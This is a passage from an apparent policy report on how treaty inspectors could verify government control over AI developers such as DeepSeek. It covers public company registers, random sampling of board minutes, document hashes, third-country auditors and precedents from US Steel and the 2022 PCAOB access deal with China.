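| Party secretary's other job | Nothing | Unknown |
| Conditions on state loans, grants or contracts | Nothing | Unknown |

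All five filed entries concern who owns or manages the shares, and nearly all the unknown entries concern rights. An assessor could therefore make a reasonable attempt at applying a percentage threshold to DeepSeek today, but could not apply a test based on special rights.

Even filed entries cannot confirm how much money the state put in, because the register records the capital that partners commit, not the price they pay for their stake. Hangzhou Chengyan's registered capital is 3.44 billion yuan, according to IT之家, but its investors reportedly paid more than 100 billion.

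Inspectors could fill in several of the unknown entries quickly. The register lists DeepSeek's directors, and inspectors could compare their careers with official biographies. The Hangzhou company's articles of association would show whether they give the AI fund a veto. If DeepSeek goes ahead with its planned Shanghai listing, its prospectus should disclose both the directors' careers and any veto. Conditions on loans and contracts would take longest to check, because a state-owned cloud provider or bank could put them in any of hundreds of documents.

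The same form would have more blanks for OpenAI, because its main business is also a Delaware company and no public register lists its shareholders. If the US government took 5% of OpenAI, outsiders would learn of it only if someone announced it. A state fund that bought 5% of DeepSeek directly should appear on the Hangzhou register within weeks.

### What board minutes could add

Charters and contracts set out a government's powers over a firm. To find out how it has used them, inspectors would need records of actual decisions, such as approving a training run, releasing a model or replacing a senior manager. For each decision, they would want the minutes, the papers directors received, and any advice from a party organization or government department. Proposals that managers withdrew matter as much as those the board approved, because managers can drop a plan when they expect the government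 to veto it.

Inspectors need not read everything. Suppose a developer's board made 40 such decisions in a year and a government intervened in four. If inspectors read the records of ten decisions chosen at random, the chance that they miss all four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

The inspectors would find at least one intervention about 70% of the time. If the government had intervened only once, the figure would fall to 25%. Both calculations assume that an intervention is visible in the papers and that the inspectors choose the sample themselves.

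The first assumption is the weaker one, because a company secretary writes the minutes afterwards, often in bland language, and they may not mention a minister's telephone call. At US Steel, inspectors could ask for a log of every request for the government's consent, but it might contain nothing about Granite City, where the government needed only a threat. In the Intel case, outsiders learned of the Commerce Department's pressure from notes that emerged in a lawsuit. Interviews with directors and protection for whistleblowers would probably reveal more than minutes alone.

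### Commercial secrets and national security

Developers will object that board papers contain their most valuable secrets, such as research plans, prices and the terms investors accepted, and governments will object that some contracts concern weapons or intelligence work. Both objections are reasonable. Each government will also suspect the other's inspectors of collecting intelligence.

Inspectors need to know who can block a training run, but not how the model works, so they can do without much of the sensitive material. A developer could let them read the relevant clauses in a closed room, black out technical details and allow no copies. The TPP lets a government mark its answers as confidential, which bars the recipient from disclosing them without permission. That is not enough if the recipient is a rival, so an AI treaty should send documents to the treaty's own staff and give other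 governments only the conclusions.

Cryptographic hashes could help inspectors detect whether a developer had rewritten documents before an inspection. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. With each declaration, a developer could deposit hashes of its charter and shareholder agreements without revealing their contents. In a later dispute, inspectors could check whether the agreement they were shown matched the deposited hash. This would not help them find an agreement whose hash the developer had never deposited.

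Outside auditors could also check the declarations. A company's auditors already see board minutes and major contracts during the annual audit. The treaty organization could choose an audit firm from a third country and ask it to certify that it had found no government rights beyond those declared.

Foreign inspectors have gained access to Chinese audit files before. Chinese law had prevented auditors in China and Hong Kong from giving American authorities access to their records, according to Free Writings & Perspectives' *Market Trends 2024 25 Disclosure on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2025). In August 2022, Chinese regulators agreed to let in the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects auditors. According to Fried and Groswald Ozery, the board could choose which firms to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff. It began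 work in September and announced in December that it had obtained full access.

US Steel's agreement with the US government offers a model for national security matters. It set up a committee of three independent directors who report to both the board and the government on whether the company is complying, according to Holland & Knight. An AI developer could have a similar monitor with a security clearance, who would read the classified contracts and answer a fixed list of questions for the treaty organization. A monitor who reported only to the home government would be useless, because the treaty needs to check that government's influence. The home government and the treaty organization would have to agree on the appointment.

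The audit agreement succeeded under the threat that Chinese companies would have to leave American stock exchanges if China kept refusing. Even so, Fried and Groswald Ozery thought it quite likely that China would some day block inspections of certain firms. An AI treaty would have no stock exchange to expel a developer from, so the nearest equivalent would be to give any developer that shut out the auditors the classification its government least wanted.
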